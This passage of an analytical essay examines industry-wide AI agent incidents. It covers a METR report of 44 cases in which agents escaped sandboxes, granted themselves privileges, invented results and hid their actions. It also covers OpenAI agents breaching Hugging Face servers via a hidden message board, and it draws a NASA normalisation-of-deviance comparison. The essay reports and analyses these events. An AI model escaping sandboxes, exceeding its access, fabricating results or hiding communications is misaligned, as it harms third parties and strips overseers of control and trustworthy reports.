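### One company or the whole industry?

Other AI companies have had trouble of this kind, which makes OpenAI's particular managers and habits a less convincing explanation. In May 2026, two months before the breach, METR published a report on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from sandboxes, some gave themselves extra privileges or invented results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The Decoder adds that Anthropic has reported agents leaving sandboxes to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's did.

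The 44 incidents in the METR report were on record before the breach, so they can't be explained by companies searching harder in response to it. Companies search harder after a scandal and find more incidents even if nothing else has changed. If a company has 100 incidents a year and goes from noticing 10 to noticing 40, it will appear to have become four times as dangerous. Any rise in disclosures after July 2026 may be due to this effect.

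The 44 incidents support the claim that the tendencies OpenAI found in its own agents are common among advanced models, but they don't show that a breach like the one at Hugging Face was coming at every developer. Inventing a test result is very different from entering another company's servers, and we can't calculate how often such incidents occur without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

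Repetition across companies is weaker evidence when the cases share a cause. If three developers had hired the same contractor to run their tests, and the contractor had isolated its machines badly, breaches at all three would mainly be evidence about the contractor. Fixing its machines would prevent most of the repeats. The shared cause could instead be a training method. OpenAI describes cheating for reward as present in all current leading language models. If a shared training method produces this cheating, the cases are again not independent, but there is no single supplier to fix, and a company that has had no breach should expect its models to have similar tendencies.

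Public incident records are also a poor guide to which companies are safer. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. If that is correct, outsiders knew of at most a third of the incidents. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's internal failures came to light only because its agents happened to hit an outside company. When agents damage only their owner's systems, there is no outside victim to report it, so the developer with the longest public list of incidents may be the most candid rather than the least safe.

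### How far the shuttle comparison goes

The weeks before the breach can be compared to the normalisation of deviance at NASA, where engineers gradually came to accept damage that the shuttle's design rules had forbidden. OpenAI's agents broke the rules on isolation in May, and no serious harm followed. They broke them again in June, and on-call staff judged that the run could continue. In July the agents took down a server, and the tests were running again two days after responders found the intrusion.

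The resemblance is weaker than this summary makes it look. At NASA, people knew of each anomaly and argued that the design could tolerate it. The leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests had not grasped that the agents had a message board, so they had not decided that it was acceptable. That is closer to Turner's account of disasters, in which different people hold pieces of a warning that nobody puts together. The remedies also differ, because an organisation that has talked itself into accepting a danger needs someone with the authority to object, while one whose staff don't know what their colleagues have seen needs better reporting.

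The on-call advice of 27 June is the best candidate for normalisation, since those responders knew about the board. OpenAI's attitude to cheating could have encouraged them. The company treats reward hacking as a long-standing problem that developers constantly patch, and points out that a good agent should find some shortcuts. Staff who see cheating every week might well treat a breakout as more of the same, as NASA's managers treated foam strikes as a maintenance issue. No published evidence shows that the responders reasoned this way, so for now this part of the comparison rests on analogy.

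The comparison understates the danger in one respect. When a developer leaves a gap open during training and agents earn rewards by using it, the next agents are more likely to search for gaps, whereas NASA's decision to accept a burnt O-ring did not make the rings on the next flight more likely to burn. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July were running a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was still open.
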